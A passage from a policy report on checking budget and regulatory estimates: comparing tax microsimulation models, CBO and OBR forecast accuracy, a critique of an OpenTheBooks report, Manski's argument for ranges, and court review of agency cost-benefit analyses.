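| Cap the state and local tax deduction at $10,000 | 155 | 164 | 1.05 |
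| Double that deduction's cap for couples and extend the higher caps past 2029 | −528 | −651 | 1.23 |
| Raise the income thresholds for the net investment income tax | −65 | −79 | 1.23 |
| Apply that tax to active owners of partnerships and S corporations | 322 | 501 | 1.56 |
| Pay the child and dependent care credit even to people who owe no income tax | −20 | −7 | 0.38 |
| Remove the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax | 2,402 | 2,862 | 1.19 |

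The models' estimates are within about 5% of each other for four of the changes and at least 19% apart for the other seven. Their estimates are closest for changes to ordinary tax rates, where the main input is taxable income, which tax returns record well. The 199A deduction depends on details of each business that the 2015 file does not report. Congress created the deduction only in 2017, so both teams had to impute those details.

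The models' comparison with JCT gave little indication of how much they would differ on increasing this deduction. The models estimate the cost of the existing deduction in 2026 at $70 billion and $62 billion, but one model's estimate of the cost of the increase is three times the other's.

A rough hand calculation suggests examining Tax-Calculator's estimate of the increase. Going from 20% to 25% makes the deduction a quarter larger, so if every owner could use the whole increase, it should cost about a quarter as much as the existing deduction. For 2029, a quarter of Tax-Simulator's figure for the existing deduction is about $20 billion, close to its $19 billion estimate for the increase. A quarter of Tax-Calculator's figure is $17 billion, but its estimate for the increase is only $6 billion.

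CRS does not explain the gap between the estimates. One possible cause is the legal limit on the deduction, which for many higher-income owners depends on the wages their business pays and the property it owns. An owner already at the limit gains nothing from a higher percentage, so Tax-Calculator's estimate would be lower if its data included more owners at the limit. Anyone able to run both models could test this by switching off the limits and checking whether the gap closes.

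The result was more surprising for the cut in the top capital gains rate, where Tax-Simulator's estimated revenue loss is $98 billion larger than Tax-Calculator's. One would expect it to be smaller, because Tax-Simulator's default elasticity for capital gains is −0.62, so people sell more assets when the rate falls and the government recovers some of the lost revenue. Tax-Calculator's default elasticity is zero. Giving both models the same elasticity would widen the gap, so CRS concludes that the difference probably comes from their estimates of who has capital gains.

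### Tracing the Social Security gap

The Social Security case best shows how open code helps an auditor. In 2026, workers and employers each pay 6.2% on earnings up to $184,500. Removing that cap raises $2,402 billion over ten years in Tax-Simulator and $2,862 billion in Tax-Calculator, a gap of $460 billion.

Splitting the totals by type of tax narrows the search considerably:

| Ten-year effect, in billions of dollars | Tax-Simulator | Tax-Calculator | Gap |
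|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | 2,814 | 2,900 | 86 |
| Individual income tax | −412 | −37 | 374 |
| Total | 2,402 | 2,862 | 460 |

The payroll tax figures differ by only 3%, or $86 billion, and $67 billion of that difference arises in 2026. Tax-Simulator reports by fiscal year, and fiscal 2026 ends in September, so it probably counts only about nine months of the new tax in that year.

Both models show a small loss of income tax revenue because they let self-employed people deduct half of their extra Social Security tax, as the law does. Tax-Simulator, unlike Tax-Calculator, also lowers wages when employers owe more payroll tax. It holds each worker's total compensation fixed, so pay or benefits must fall by the amount of the added tax, and it takes 85% of that reduction from wages. The workers then owe less income tax.

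For an employee who earns $100,000 above the cap, the employer and the employee each owe another $6,200, so payroll tax rises by $12,400. Tax-Calculator counts no other change in revenue. Tax-Simulator also lowers wages by 85% of $6,200, or $5,270, which reduces income tax revenue by about $1,840 at a 35% rate. That loss is 15% of the new payroll tax, about the same share that Tax-Simulator loses overall ($412 billion out of $2,814 billion), although the overall figure includes the deduction for the self-employed. If Tax-Calculator had lost the same additional $374 billion, its total would have been $2,488 billion, less than 4% above Tax-Simulator's.

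CRS found the assumption by reading the source code and talking to the Budget Lab's staff. An outsider with only the two totals might have attributed the difference to the data or to a mistake. CBO and JCT make a similar assumption, so Tax-Simulator probably better predicts how they would score this change. Neither program's code can show whether employers would actually cut pay by the full amount, or how quickly, because that depends on the labor market.

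### When agreement misleads

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy if they share much of their data. Tax-Simulator and Tax-Calculator both start from the 2015 IRS file, as do most other outside tax models, so a gap in that file could push all their estimates in the same direction. For the lower rates on capital gains and dividends, the two models' 2026 estimates differ by less than 1%, but both are about 15% above JCT's. Someone who had seen only the open models' estimates might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

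Models can also agree by coincidence. The models are within 2% of each other on taxing capital gains as ordinary income, even though their default elasticities differ and their data on gains apparently do too. If the tax rate on gains rose from 20% to 40%, a model in which gains fall from $160 billion to $130 billion would show a revenue increase of $20 billion, and so would a model in which gains stay at $100 billion. CRS does not say whether offsetting differences like these explain the agreement here, but rerunning Tax-Simulator with an elasticity of zero would be a simple way to find out.

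A model's agreement with an official estimate is weak evidence that the estimate is right if the modelers aimed to match it. The Tax Policy Center tries to calibrate its imputations to JCT's published estimates whenever it can, which is sensible if the purpose is to predict JCT's score. But the center does not always follow JCT. Treasury's estimate for the new deduction for interest on car loans was much lower than JCT's, and the center used early data from the 2025 filing season to settle on a figure closer to Treasury's. Checking an estimate against new data seems to provide better evidence than agreement among several models that share the same source.

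### Checking the tax calculator by itself

Outsiders can test a microsimulation's tax calculator quite thoroughly without confidential data. This part of the model applies written rules to a household, so two teams can program the same law separately and compare their results for the same family.

For many years the standard program for this was TAXSIM, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. NBER's *Taxation, taxpayer behavior and economic activity* (2019) compares TAXSIM's calculations to those of tax preparation software and presents the program as a source of information independent of Treasury and JCT. Tax-Calculator's developers check its tax logic against TAXSIM.

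PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that builds open-source tax and benefit models, offers a replacement for TAXSIM that accepts the same inputs and returns the same outputs. PolicyEngine's *The next chapter of TAXSIM* says the nonprofit built this emulator under an agreement with NBER and TAXSIM's creator, Daniel Feenberg. Requests for tax years from 2021 onward go to PolicyEngine's engine, whose code anyone can read, and requests for earlier years still go to TAXSIM. PolicyEngine has compared its engine with TAXSIM on thousands of survey households since 2021, and a further comparison included models from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

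The comparison tool runs each household through both programs, counts federal or state taxes as matching if they are within $15, and lists every mismatch. This is a good way to find an incorrectly programmed credit. The tolerance is small for one family, but a $15 error in the same direction on about 160 million returns would total $2.4 billion a year. The comparison also becomes a weaker test over time if developers resolve mismatches by copying the other program instead of checking the law.

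Even with correct tax rules, a model can miscalculate taxes if its income data are wrong. *The Accuracy of Tax Imputations* (Meyer, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared taxes calculated from survey answers with taxes calculated from linked tax records. For federal income tax, the survey-only figures were off by an average of 10% of a family's adjusted gross income, which would be $6,000 for a family with $60,000. Adding a limited amount of tax data reduced the average error to about 2%. Two calculators could therefore agree to within $15 on a family's tax and both be wrong by thousands of dollars.

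Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues (2026) describe PolicyEngine's software in *policyengine*, a paper that two people reviewed before the Journal of Open Source Software published it. The journal's reviewers mainly check whether a program installs, works as described and has adequate tests, so their approval is little evidence that any particular revenue estimate is accurate.

### What outsiders still cannot get

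Someone who wanted to reproduce the CRS comparison could download the code for both models but not the full data, which require the restricted 2015 file. CRS is not allowed to share its copy and refers readers to the IRS. But the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats* page says that the files for 2012 through 2015 are no longer available and that an artificial file simulating real returns will replace them "in the next few months". The IRS's *Statistics of Income Releases* (2026) listed no such file for July through September. Tax-Calculator also runs on public Census survey data, but this version gives different estimates, and CRS recommends it only for learning how the model works.

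Researchers could use an artificial file to write and debug a program, then ask the IRS to run the finished program on real returns and send back only the results. This would come much closer to auditing JCT's numbers than anything outsiders can do with an aged sample from 2015.

The other way to get access to real tax returns has become more limited. Johnson reports in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration* that the IRS has suspended the program that let qualified outside researchers work with anonymized tax records. The program had supported almost 100 projects since 2012, but staff cuts left the IRS with too few people to supervise them.

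Outside modelers also lack JCT's assumptions about behavior. According to the Tax Policy Center, JCT says that its elasticity of taxable income varies with income but does not publish the values. The center chose elasticities that closely match an example JCT once published, and it infers from later estimates that its elasticities are still broadly similar to JCT's. But several combinations of data and elasticities could produce the same totals, so the inference is uncertain. JCT could resolve this by publishing a one-page table of its elasticities, which would reveal nothing about any taxpayer.

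PolicyEngine tries to get around the data problem by improving the public Census survey. It fills in income details from IRS data, reweights the households to match official totals, and publishes its method so that others can substitute their own. This makes its work much easier to rerun, but its IRS data come from the same public use files that the other models use, so it is not fully independent of them.

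European researchers are in a somewhat better position. The European Commission maintains EUROMOD, a model of taxes and benefits in every EU country, and anyone can download its software and coded rules. Its household records are not public, but researchers at recognized institutions can apply for them and rerun a published estimate on the original data. These records come from surveys, however, which tend to miss a good deal of income at the very top. OpenFisca, which began in France, provides a free engine for writing tax and benefit law as code, and PolicyEngine developed its own engine from it.

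## Comparing estimates with what happened

Two models can produce similar estimates that are both wrong, so people also compare estimates with what happened. Retrospective accuracy is how close past estimates came to actual outcomes. Outsiders can measure it without seeing code or confidential data, which is why some people treat a good record as a reason to trust a system they cannot inspect.

CBO compares its projections with the results every year. The errors below, given as percentages of GDP, are from its projections of the federal deficit, usually made a few months before the fiscal year began. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical report by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open spending records, collects them from CBO's own reviews. A plus sign means CBO projected too large a deficit.

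| Fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | +0.5 | +3.9 | +0.8 | −3.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 |

Analysts usually summarize errors like these in three ways:

- The mean error, or bias, is the ordinary average, Σ*e*ᵢ / *n*. Here it is 0.9 / 6, or about 0.15.
- The mean absolute error ignores the signs, Σ|*e*ᵢ| / *n*. Here it is 10.9 / 6, or about 1.8.
- The root mean square error squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, √(Σ*e*ᵢ² / *n*). Here it is about 2.3.

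The bias is close to zero only because the large errors of 2021 and 2023 cancel. A committee can use the bias to check whether CBO is slanting its projections, and the other two measures to judge how far off next year's number might be. The root mean square error is the largest of the three because squaring gives extra weight to big misses.

### Fiscal year 2025 and the tariffs

In its review of fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) focuses on its June 2024 projections because it scored most bills affecting that year against them. It also examines an update from January 2025. The table shows projected minus actual amounts in billions of dollars.

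| | June 2024 projection | January 2025 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Revenues | −334 (−6%) | −203 (−4%) |
| Revenues without customs duties | −216 (−4%) | −89 (−2%) |
| Outlays (spending) | −121 (−2%) | −102 (−1%) |
| Deficit | +214 (0.7% of GDP) | +101 (0.3% of GDP) |
| Deficit without customs duties | +95 (0.3% of GDP) | −13 (almost zero) |

The last figure in the table makes CBO look more accurate than it was. CBO came within $13 billion of a deficit of almost $2 trillion because it underestimated both revenues and spending by roughly $100 billion, and the two errors mostly canceled out.

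Among revenue sources, CBO's projections of customs duties had the largest percentage error. The government collected $195 billion, while CBO had projected $76 billion in June 2024 and about $81 billion in January 2025. (The text of CBO's review gives $76 billion for January as well, but its table shows a gap of $114 billion, which implies about $81 billion.) CBO based the January projection on the tariffs in force on January 17, 2025, and the new administration began raising tariffs in February.

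Under a long-standing agreement with the budget committees, CBO leaves a change in administrative policy out of its projections until the administration has taken a clear, official and public action that specifies the change. CBO could therefore project constant tariffs even if its staff expected them to change. It still counts the resulting gap as a projection error, because it often cannot separate the effects of administrative changes from other effects on the budget. Removing customs duties from the comparison is only a rough correction, because it leaves in, for instance, the effect of tariffs on income taxes and the effects of the administration's immigration policy, which probably reduced revenue.

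CBO has sometimes excluded such surprises from its figures. When the Supreme Court blocked the previous administration's plan to cancel student loans in June 2023, CBO (2024) left the budgetary effects out of its analysis of that year's accuracy because of their "unusual size and nature". Tariffs in 2025 were arguably just as unusual. It is probably better to publish results both with and without such events every time, as CBO did for 2025, because an agency that chooses its exclusions afterward can make its forecasts look more accurate than they were.

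### Four decades of projections

Historically, CBO's projections for the coming fiscal year have been off by an average of about 6% for revenues, 3% for outlays and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. They overstated the deficit about two-thirds of the time. Revenue errors are large partly because revenue depends on things that are hard to predict, like corporate profits and the stock market. The average error is 18% for corporate income taxes, compared with 3% for payroll taxes.

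Errors grow with the length of the projection. CBO has overestimated revenues by an average of 1.2% for the coming year but 5.6% for the sixth year of the projection, according to its *Accuracy of Projections*. CBO (2023) found a similar pattern for spending. By then it had made 16 projections of total outlays for the eleventh year, and all were too high, more than half of them by over 10%.

Interest on the debt explains much of this. In March 2011, CBO projected that ten-year Treasury notes would pay an average of 4.8% through 2021, and that net interest would exceed $940 billion in 2021. The notes paid an average of 2.1%, and net interest was about $350 billion. On average, CBO's eleventh-year projections of net interest were more than double the actual amount. Other forecasters also failed to predict the long fall in interest rates.

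Comparing estimates with outcomes can reveal a persistent error like this, while rerunning the code cannot. How a reader should respond is less clear. Lowering CBO's 2021 interest rate forecast to correct for the bias would have made the forecast less accurate, because rates rose sharply in 2022.

CBO (2023) also compared its economic forecasts with those of the administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table shows root mean square errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of five-year averages.

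| | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output after inflation | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on three-month Treasury bills | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

CBO's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the administration's on most measures and about as accurate as the private forecasters'. The administration's five-year growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.5 percentage points, and CBO's by 0.2, but the administration's interest rate forecasts were less biased. Part of the gap in growth errors may exist because the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies.

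The similarity to Blue Chip is decent evidence that CBO does not slant its economic forecasts to please anyone in Congress, since most private forecasters have little reason to do so. It is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because all three groups missed the same recessions, changes in productivity and swings in oil prices.

### Why a score is harder to check than a baseline

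Outsiders can eventually compare a baseline with actual revenue, but they can never observe the counterfactual that a score depends on. CBO's accuracy record therefore mostly covers its baselines, even though Congress uses scores when it votes on bills.

Let *R*₁ be revenue in a given year with the bill and *R*₀ revenue without it, and let hats mark estimates. The score is *R̂*₁ − *R̂*₀, and its error is

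(*R̂*₁ − *R*₁) − (*R̂*₀ − *R*₀).

Once the bill becomes law, the Treasury reports *R*₁, so anyone can calculate the first bracket. The second requires *R*₀, the revenue there would have been without the bill, which nobody can observe. If an unexpected recession reduces revenue equally with or without the bill, the two errors cancel and the score may still be exactly right. Total revenue can also match the forecast even though the bill raised nothing, if two mistakes offset each other in the first bracket.

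Most bills also have effects too small to show up in the totals. CBO's typical revenue error of 6% would be about $310 billion in 2025. If a bill was supposed to raise $20 billion that year and raised only $5 billion, nobody could tell from total revenue.

CBO's annual reviews include its scores in a limited way. Before comparing a projection with the outcome, the agency adds its estimates of the effects of laws enacted since the projection, so any mistake in those estimates becomes part of the error. In March 2020, for example, CBO projected outlays of $4,817 billion for 2021. Congress then passed pandemic laws that CBO estimated would add $2,202 billion, which brought the projection to $7,018 billion after a small accounting adjustment. Actual outlays were $6,827 billion, so the error was $191 billion, or about 3%.

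That is a good result for a year in which new laws increased spending by almost half. But it does not show that the scores of those laws were accurate, because one relief program could have cost far more than its score and another far less. CBO attributes $82 billion of the error to the economy and $108 billion to "technical" factors, which include errors in estimating the effects of legislation and all other errors that the economic forecast does not explain.

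Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a law by looking at people or places it did not affect. The Virginia study behind CBO's SNAP estimate used an age limit to do this. Such studies can be convincing, but they take years, and most provisions have no age limit that can be used this way.

### Medicare drugs, the Affordable Care Act and energy credits

How well outsiders can test a score depends largely on how the law works. Medicare Part D, the prescription drug benefit Congress created in 2003, is one of the easier cases. It was a new program with its own budget line, and its spending would have been zero without the law, so the counterfactual for this part of the score is known. Over its first ten years, the program cost about a third less than CBO had estimated.

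The reasons matter for judging CBO. Fewer people enrolled than it expected, which was a misjudgment about the program. Drug spending also grew slowly across the country as popular medicines lost their patents and cheaper generics replaced them. Missing that was mostly a misjudgment about drug prices, and it would have thrown off any estimate of the cost of covering drugs. Supporters also credit competition among the private insurers that run the program. Checking how much that contributed does require a counterfactual, as does checking whether better access to drugs kept people out of the hospital and saved Medicare money elsewhere.

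The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) mixed new programs with changes to old ones. Outsiders can follow its insurance subsidies and Medicaid expansion in the budget, but the act also reduced Medicare's payments to hospitals and changed many taxes. In 2014, CBO and JCT said they could keep updating their estimates for the new coverage programs but could no longer isolate the effects of most of the other provisions, because these had become part of existing programs and the tax code. They had originally estimated that the act would reduce the deficit, and nobody has been able to check that estimate from the budget alone.

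Even the coverage provisions are an imperfect test of CBO's projections. OpenTheBooks reports that insurance subsidies and a related program cost $694 billion from 2014 to 2024, compared with the nearly $1 trillion that CBO projected in 2014, while the Medicaid expansion cost $873 billion instead of $802 billion. If the periods match, total spending was more than 10% below the projection. But Congress later repealed the penalty for going without insurance and expanded the subsidies in 2021, and the pandemic kept millions of people on Medicaid for longer. The Supreme Court had earlier made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, which changed the conditions assumed in the original score but let researchers compare states that expanded with states that did not.

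The cost of the clean energy credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act is even harder to compare with the original estimate. Some credits were new, so the amount people claimed is close to their direct cost. Others extended or enlarged existing credits for wind and solar power, and people would have made some of those claims without the act. By 2024, official projections of the credits' cost had risen a great deal. CBO attributed this partly to market developments and partly to new emissions standards, which were likely to increase sales of electric cars and therefore claims for the credit. As with the tariffs, there is a question of whether the increase from the new standards counts as an error in the score.

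The 2025 reconciliation act ended or restricted many of the credits well before the ten years were over, so there will never be a full set of outcomes to compare with the original score.

### Assessing the OpenTheBooks report

OpenTheBooks accepts that CBO's routine forecasts are generally accurate but argues that the agency's scores of major bills are "far off the mark". It also reports the accusation that CBO underestimates the cost of Democratic initiatives and overestimates the revenue lost from Republican tax cuts. Its main examples vary a lot in quality.

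| Example | Earlier figure | Later figure | What the comparison mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 stimulus act | $787 billion, 2009–2019 | Nearly $840 billion, 2009–2019 | Nothing obvious; the difference is 7% |
| Extra $25 a week for unemployed people, in the same act | $39.2 billion | $64 billion | A misjudged provision and a misjudged economy |
| ACA insurance coverage | $788 billion, 2010–2019 | $1.76 trillion, 2012–2022 | Different years, and net cost with gross cost |
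| Expanded child tax credit, 2021 | $109 billion | $185 billion | The original policy and an extension of it |
| 2022 reconciliation act | Deficits fall by $238 billion | Deficits rise by $300 billion | Different years, and two projections |

OpenTheBooks calls the ACA example "a trillion-dollar miss". It admits that the later estimate covers three more years in which the main provisions were in force, but presents the difference as a 123% higher cost "for a decade of policy". The $1.76 trillion is a gross figure, while the $788 billion subtracts penalties and other offsetting amounts. CBO's net estimate for 2012 through 2022 was about $1.25 trillion. Averaged over the years after coverage began, the net cost is roughly $131 billion a year in the first estimate (six years) and $139 billion in the second (nine years). Nearly all of the trillion-dollar difference therefore comes from including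 more years and comparing a gross figure with a net one. Both estimates are projections, so comparing them cannot show how accurate either was.

The child tax credit example is no better, because an estimate of what it would cost to extend a policy is for a different policy and doesn't correct the original estimate.

The energy credits are a stronger example. OpenTheBooks compares the original $400 billion in energy investments and credits with a later cost of $786 billion for the credits. It gives the later period as 2024–2044, apparently a mistake for 2024–2034. Over the shorter period, the annual cost rises from about $40 billion to about $71 billion, a large revision even after allowing for the later years. (Over the longer period, it would have fallen slightly.) But JCT, which discloses less than CBO, estimated the tax credits, so the example is more relevant to JCT's estimates than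 to CBO's.

None of this evidence could establish political bias. All four laws OpenTheBooks examines passed under Democratic majorities, so it has no Republican tax cut to compare them with. It took the figures for the child tax credit and unemployment benefits from another group's list of CBO's ten worst blunders, and any forecaster's ten worst errors will look terrible. A fair test would choose the bills before looking at the results, for example by taking every law since 2000 with a score above $100 billion. It would compare the same provisions over the same years and, as far as possible, separate out the effects of later changes in law. This would be a good project for a university or Congress's own auditors, though the results might reflect poorly on CBO.

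### Looking back at regulations

Agencies' estimates of a rule's costs and benefits are often harder to check against outcomes than budget estimates are. The Treasury records what the government spends, but nobody keeps a national account of what factories spend on filters because of a particular rule. Researchers have to survey the firms, use engineering data or study what happened to pollution and injuries.

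*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known comparison. It compares cost estimates made before and after 28 rules took effect, and counts an earlier estimate as accurate if it was within 25% of the later one. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

The study also found that for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the price of one filter, were often accurate, and the errors were about equally likely to be too high or too low. The agencies had more often misjudged the quantity. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install filters at $1 million each, but only 700 do. The total cost is $700 million instead of $1 billion, even though the agency estimated the price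 correctly. If the other 300 factories ignored the rule or already had filters, the rule also prevented less pollution than the agency claimed, so its estimate of the benefits was too high for the same reason. This complicates the argument, often made by critics of industry, that the study's first finding proves regulation is cheaper than it looks.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, were the exception. The agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for these rules, apparently because firms found cheaper ways to comply than the regulators had expected.

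The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that reviews major rules, also examined benefits in its 2005 report to Congress, *Validating Regulatory Analysis*. It collected 47 rules with before-and-after estimates. The original ratio of benefits to costs was accurate for 11, too high for 22 and too low for 14. OMB concluded that agencies tend to overestimate both benefits and costs, but benefits more. Harrington later examined a larger set of rules and found that the ratios were too high about as often as they were too low, so the evidence that agencies overestimate benefits more than costs is not very strong.

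Both studies cover only rules that someone had already chosen to revisit. Researchers may prefer rules that were controversial, went badly or left good data, so the 28 or 47 rules are not a random sample of the thousands that agencies have issued. The later estimates also require an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. A factory might have bought a cleaner machine anyway when the old one wore out, and if researchers attribute the machine's full cost to the rule, the "actual" cost will be too high.

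### Britain's forecast evaluations

UK law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. In its forecast evaluation reports, the OBR tries to break down each error by cause, such as surprises in the economy, later changes in policy and mistakes in predicting receipts or spending for a given state of the economy.

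The OBR's most persistent error resembles CBO's trouble with interest rates. It repeatedly expected growth in productivity (output per hour of work) to return to near its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, and these forecasts repeatedly proved too optimistic. It made large downward revisions in 2017 and 2025. Annual evaluations made the pattern obvious, but the OBR could not determine from them when to stop forecasting a recovery that might have been about to start.

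Parliament also requires the OBR to assume that the government will carry out its stated policy. For years, that policy was to raise fuel duty with inflation, but from 2011 to 2025 chancellors repeatedly announced that they would not do so that year. The OBR had to include the increase in its forecast each year and then remove it. As with American tariffs, the resulting error reflects politicians' decisions more than the quality of the forecasting.

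Unlike CBO, the OBR scrutinizes the government's estimates of individual tax and spending measures and gives each new one an uncertainty rating from low to very high. The ratings are vague, but they show readers that some figures in a table may deserve less confidence than others. The OBR also returns to some estimates later. One that proved much too high was for a deal to tax British residents' hidden accounts in Switzerland. Officials expected the deal to raise more than £3 billion in 2013–14, but it raised far less. The account owners would have paid almost nothing without the deal, so the receipts measure its effect almost directly.

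### Manski's charge of "incredible certitude"

The economist Charles Manski thinks most policy analysis should carry a much stronger warning. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he accuses analysts of making exact predictions that rest on poorly supported assumptions. He relies on what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. An analyst usually has to assume a great deal to get a single number, so one who assumes only what the evidence supports will often end up with a range, sometimes a wide one.

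Manski's leading example of a "conventional certitude", a number that people agree to treat as true because the process requires one, is CBO scoring. In March 2010, CBO told Congress that the health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski thought highly of CBO's reputation for impartiality, but he argued that nobody could know the effect of such a complex law nearly that precisely. Politicians and journalists still repeated the figure as if someone had measured it.

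He wants CBO to publish ranges instead. He considered that Congress might be better off with the convention, but worried that the agreement to accept the scores at face value would eventually break down. He thought CBO would do better to admit its uncertainty before that happened. The OpenTheBooks report is roughly what he feared. Its readers might have found a revision of several hundred billion dollars less scandalous if the original score had included a range.

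CBO (2026) calls its economic projections "highly uncertain". It also publishes some ranges based on its past errors. In 2023, for instance, CBO expected economic growth to average 1.9% over five years and estimated a two-thirds chance that the average would fall between 0.6% and 3.1%.

Outsiders can check such ranges against actual results. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *CBO’s Report on Errors in Its Projections Shows Need for Congress* (2019), CBO said there was a two-thirds chance that the deficit in a coming fiscal year would differ from its projection by no more than 1.1% of GDP. The deficit was within that range in four of the six years from 2020 through 2025, counting 2024, when it was right at the edge. In the other two years, the error was more than three times that limit. Six years prove very little, but CBO had left a one-third chance that the deficit would fall outside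 the range, so the results were about what it predicted.

These ranges mostly don't address Manski's complaint, because they apply to baselines and his example was a score. CBO says that calculating ranges for scores would cause delay, and enforcing budget rules requires a single number. The need for a single number is not a serious obstacle, since Congress could enforce the middle figure and still see the range. Delay is a reasonable objection for a minor bill, but not for a trillion-dollar act that takes months to write.

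A more basic difficulty is that no one can observe what would have happened without the law. CBO builds its baseline ranges from decades of measured errors, but it has no comparable record of errors for scores. It would have to build those ranges from its assumptions instead, for example by recalculating the score with a higher and a lower response from taxpayers. Such a range would depend on the analysts' judgment about which responses are plausible, and events might never show whether it was too narrow. Congress would still learn more from it than from the single figure of $138 billion, including which assumption to debate.

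## Challenging an analysis in court

An outsider who finds a mistake in a CBO score can publish it, but CBO does not have to answer. A regulatory agency often does, because its analysis is contestable, meaning that someone affected by the decision can force the agency to answer an objection before a body that can void the result. For federal regulations, that body is usually an appeals court. Nobody can sue over a budget score this way because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs these suits, does not cover Congress or its offices.

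### From comment to lawsuit

An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and responds to the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. This process is called notice and comment. Suppose an agency proposes requiring factories to install filters, which it estimates cost $1 million each. A trade association submits invoices showing that its members paid $2 million. The agency can change its estimate or explain why the invoices are unusual. If it ignores the invoices, the association has a good argument in court.

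The administrative record consists of the proposal, the comments and the studies the agency considered. Judges generally decide the case on this record without hearing new experts, so a critic who spots an error after the comment period may be too late. They also judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers offer later. The critic must also show a concrete injury, which is easy for a company that has to buy filters but nearly impossible for an economist who only disagrees with the analysis.

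The act tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what this means in *State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it thought people would detach the belts. The Court held that, even if this was true, the agency should have considered requiring airbags. It said a rule is arbitrary if the agency:

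- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion or the agency's expertise

Judges are not supposed to replace the agency's judgment with their own. A court that finds one of these failures sends the rule back and usually voids it in the meantime, but the agency can often adopt the same rule again with better reasons. Arbitrary-and-capricious review therefore tests whether the agency reasoned properly from its record, so an estimate can pass even if it is very inaccurate.

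### Four analyses that failed

In *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Cecot and Viscusi (2015) divide the flaws that can lead a court to reject an analysis into leaving out something important, using unreasonable methods or assumptions, and failing to disclose how the analysis works. The best-known cases include examples of each.

*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) concerned a ban on almost all asbestos products. The law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection, but the agency had compared the ban only with no further regulation. The court said it could not tell whether a milder rule would have been enough. It also criticized the EPA for ignoring the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which may also cause cancer.

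The court also objected to how EPA discounted benefits, and wanted it to treat benefits and costs consistently. Discounting converts future amounts to their value today. At 3% a year, $150 million of benefits in 30 years is worth about $62 million now, so a rule that costs $100 million today would pass only if those benefits were not discounted. Discounting matters for asbestos because the cancers usually appear decades after exposure. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted them. Cecot and Viscusi note that the court applied a stricter standard than usual, and that it is unclear whether any single error in method would have been enough to defeat the ban.

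In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the court found the economic reasoning of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) weak. The SEC had required companies to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders on the ballot sent to all shareholders. *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig 2018) lists the flaws the court found. For example, the SEC had ignored what companies would spend to oppose these candidates and had relied on weak studies over more persuasive ones. It had also assumed frequent use of the rule when estimating benefits but infrequent use when estimating costs.

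A hypothetical example shows why that last mistake is serious. Suppose a rule produces $2 million in benefits and $3 million in costs for each contested election. An agency that counts 50 elections for the benefits and 20 for the costs will report a net gain of $40 million. If it used the same number for both, it would report a net loss of $1 million per election. A judge can see this error without training in economics, but may need that training to decide which studies are more persuasive.

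*Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007) is the most relevant case for models. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had justified longer driving hours for truckers partly with a model of how fatigue affects crash risk, but it did not disclose the model's methodology in time for public comment. The court struck down the relevant parts of the rule for that reason and because of a "complete lack of explanation" for an important step in the analysis. In 2004 the same court had rejected an earlier version of the rule, in part because the agency left out the effect of long hours at the wheel, citing a lack of precise data. The court said uncertainty about the size of an effect was no reason to ignore it.

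The drivers' victory had a limited effect on the policy. The agency brought back the 11-hour daily limit with more justification, and truckers can still drive 11 hours. According to Cecot and Viscusi, the litigation lasted more than ten years before the court approved the agency's rules on hours.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against EPA because the agency had ignored cost when it decided whether to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. EPA had a detailed impact analysis but refused to rely on it for that decision, saying cost was irrelevant to whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary." The analysis put the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The benefits EPA could value from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves were only $4 million to $6 million, but the same equipment would also reduce fine particles, which brought total benefits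 to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Court did not say whether the benefits from fine particles should count. Sunstein (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review*, notes that the Court required some consideration of cost but did not embrace a general duty to quantify.

So an agency can lose in court even when its analysis shows large net benefits. This makes legal sense, because judges review the reasons the agency gave, but readers may learn little from the decision about the quality of the numbers.

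### How often courts find fault

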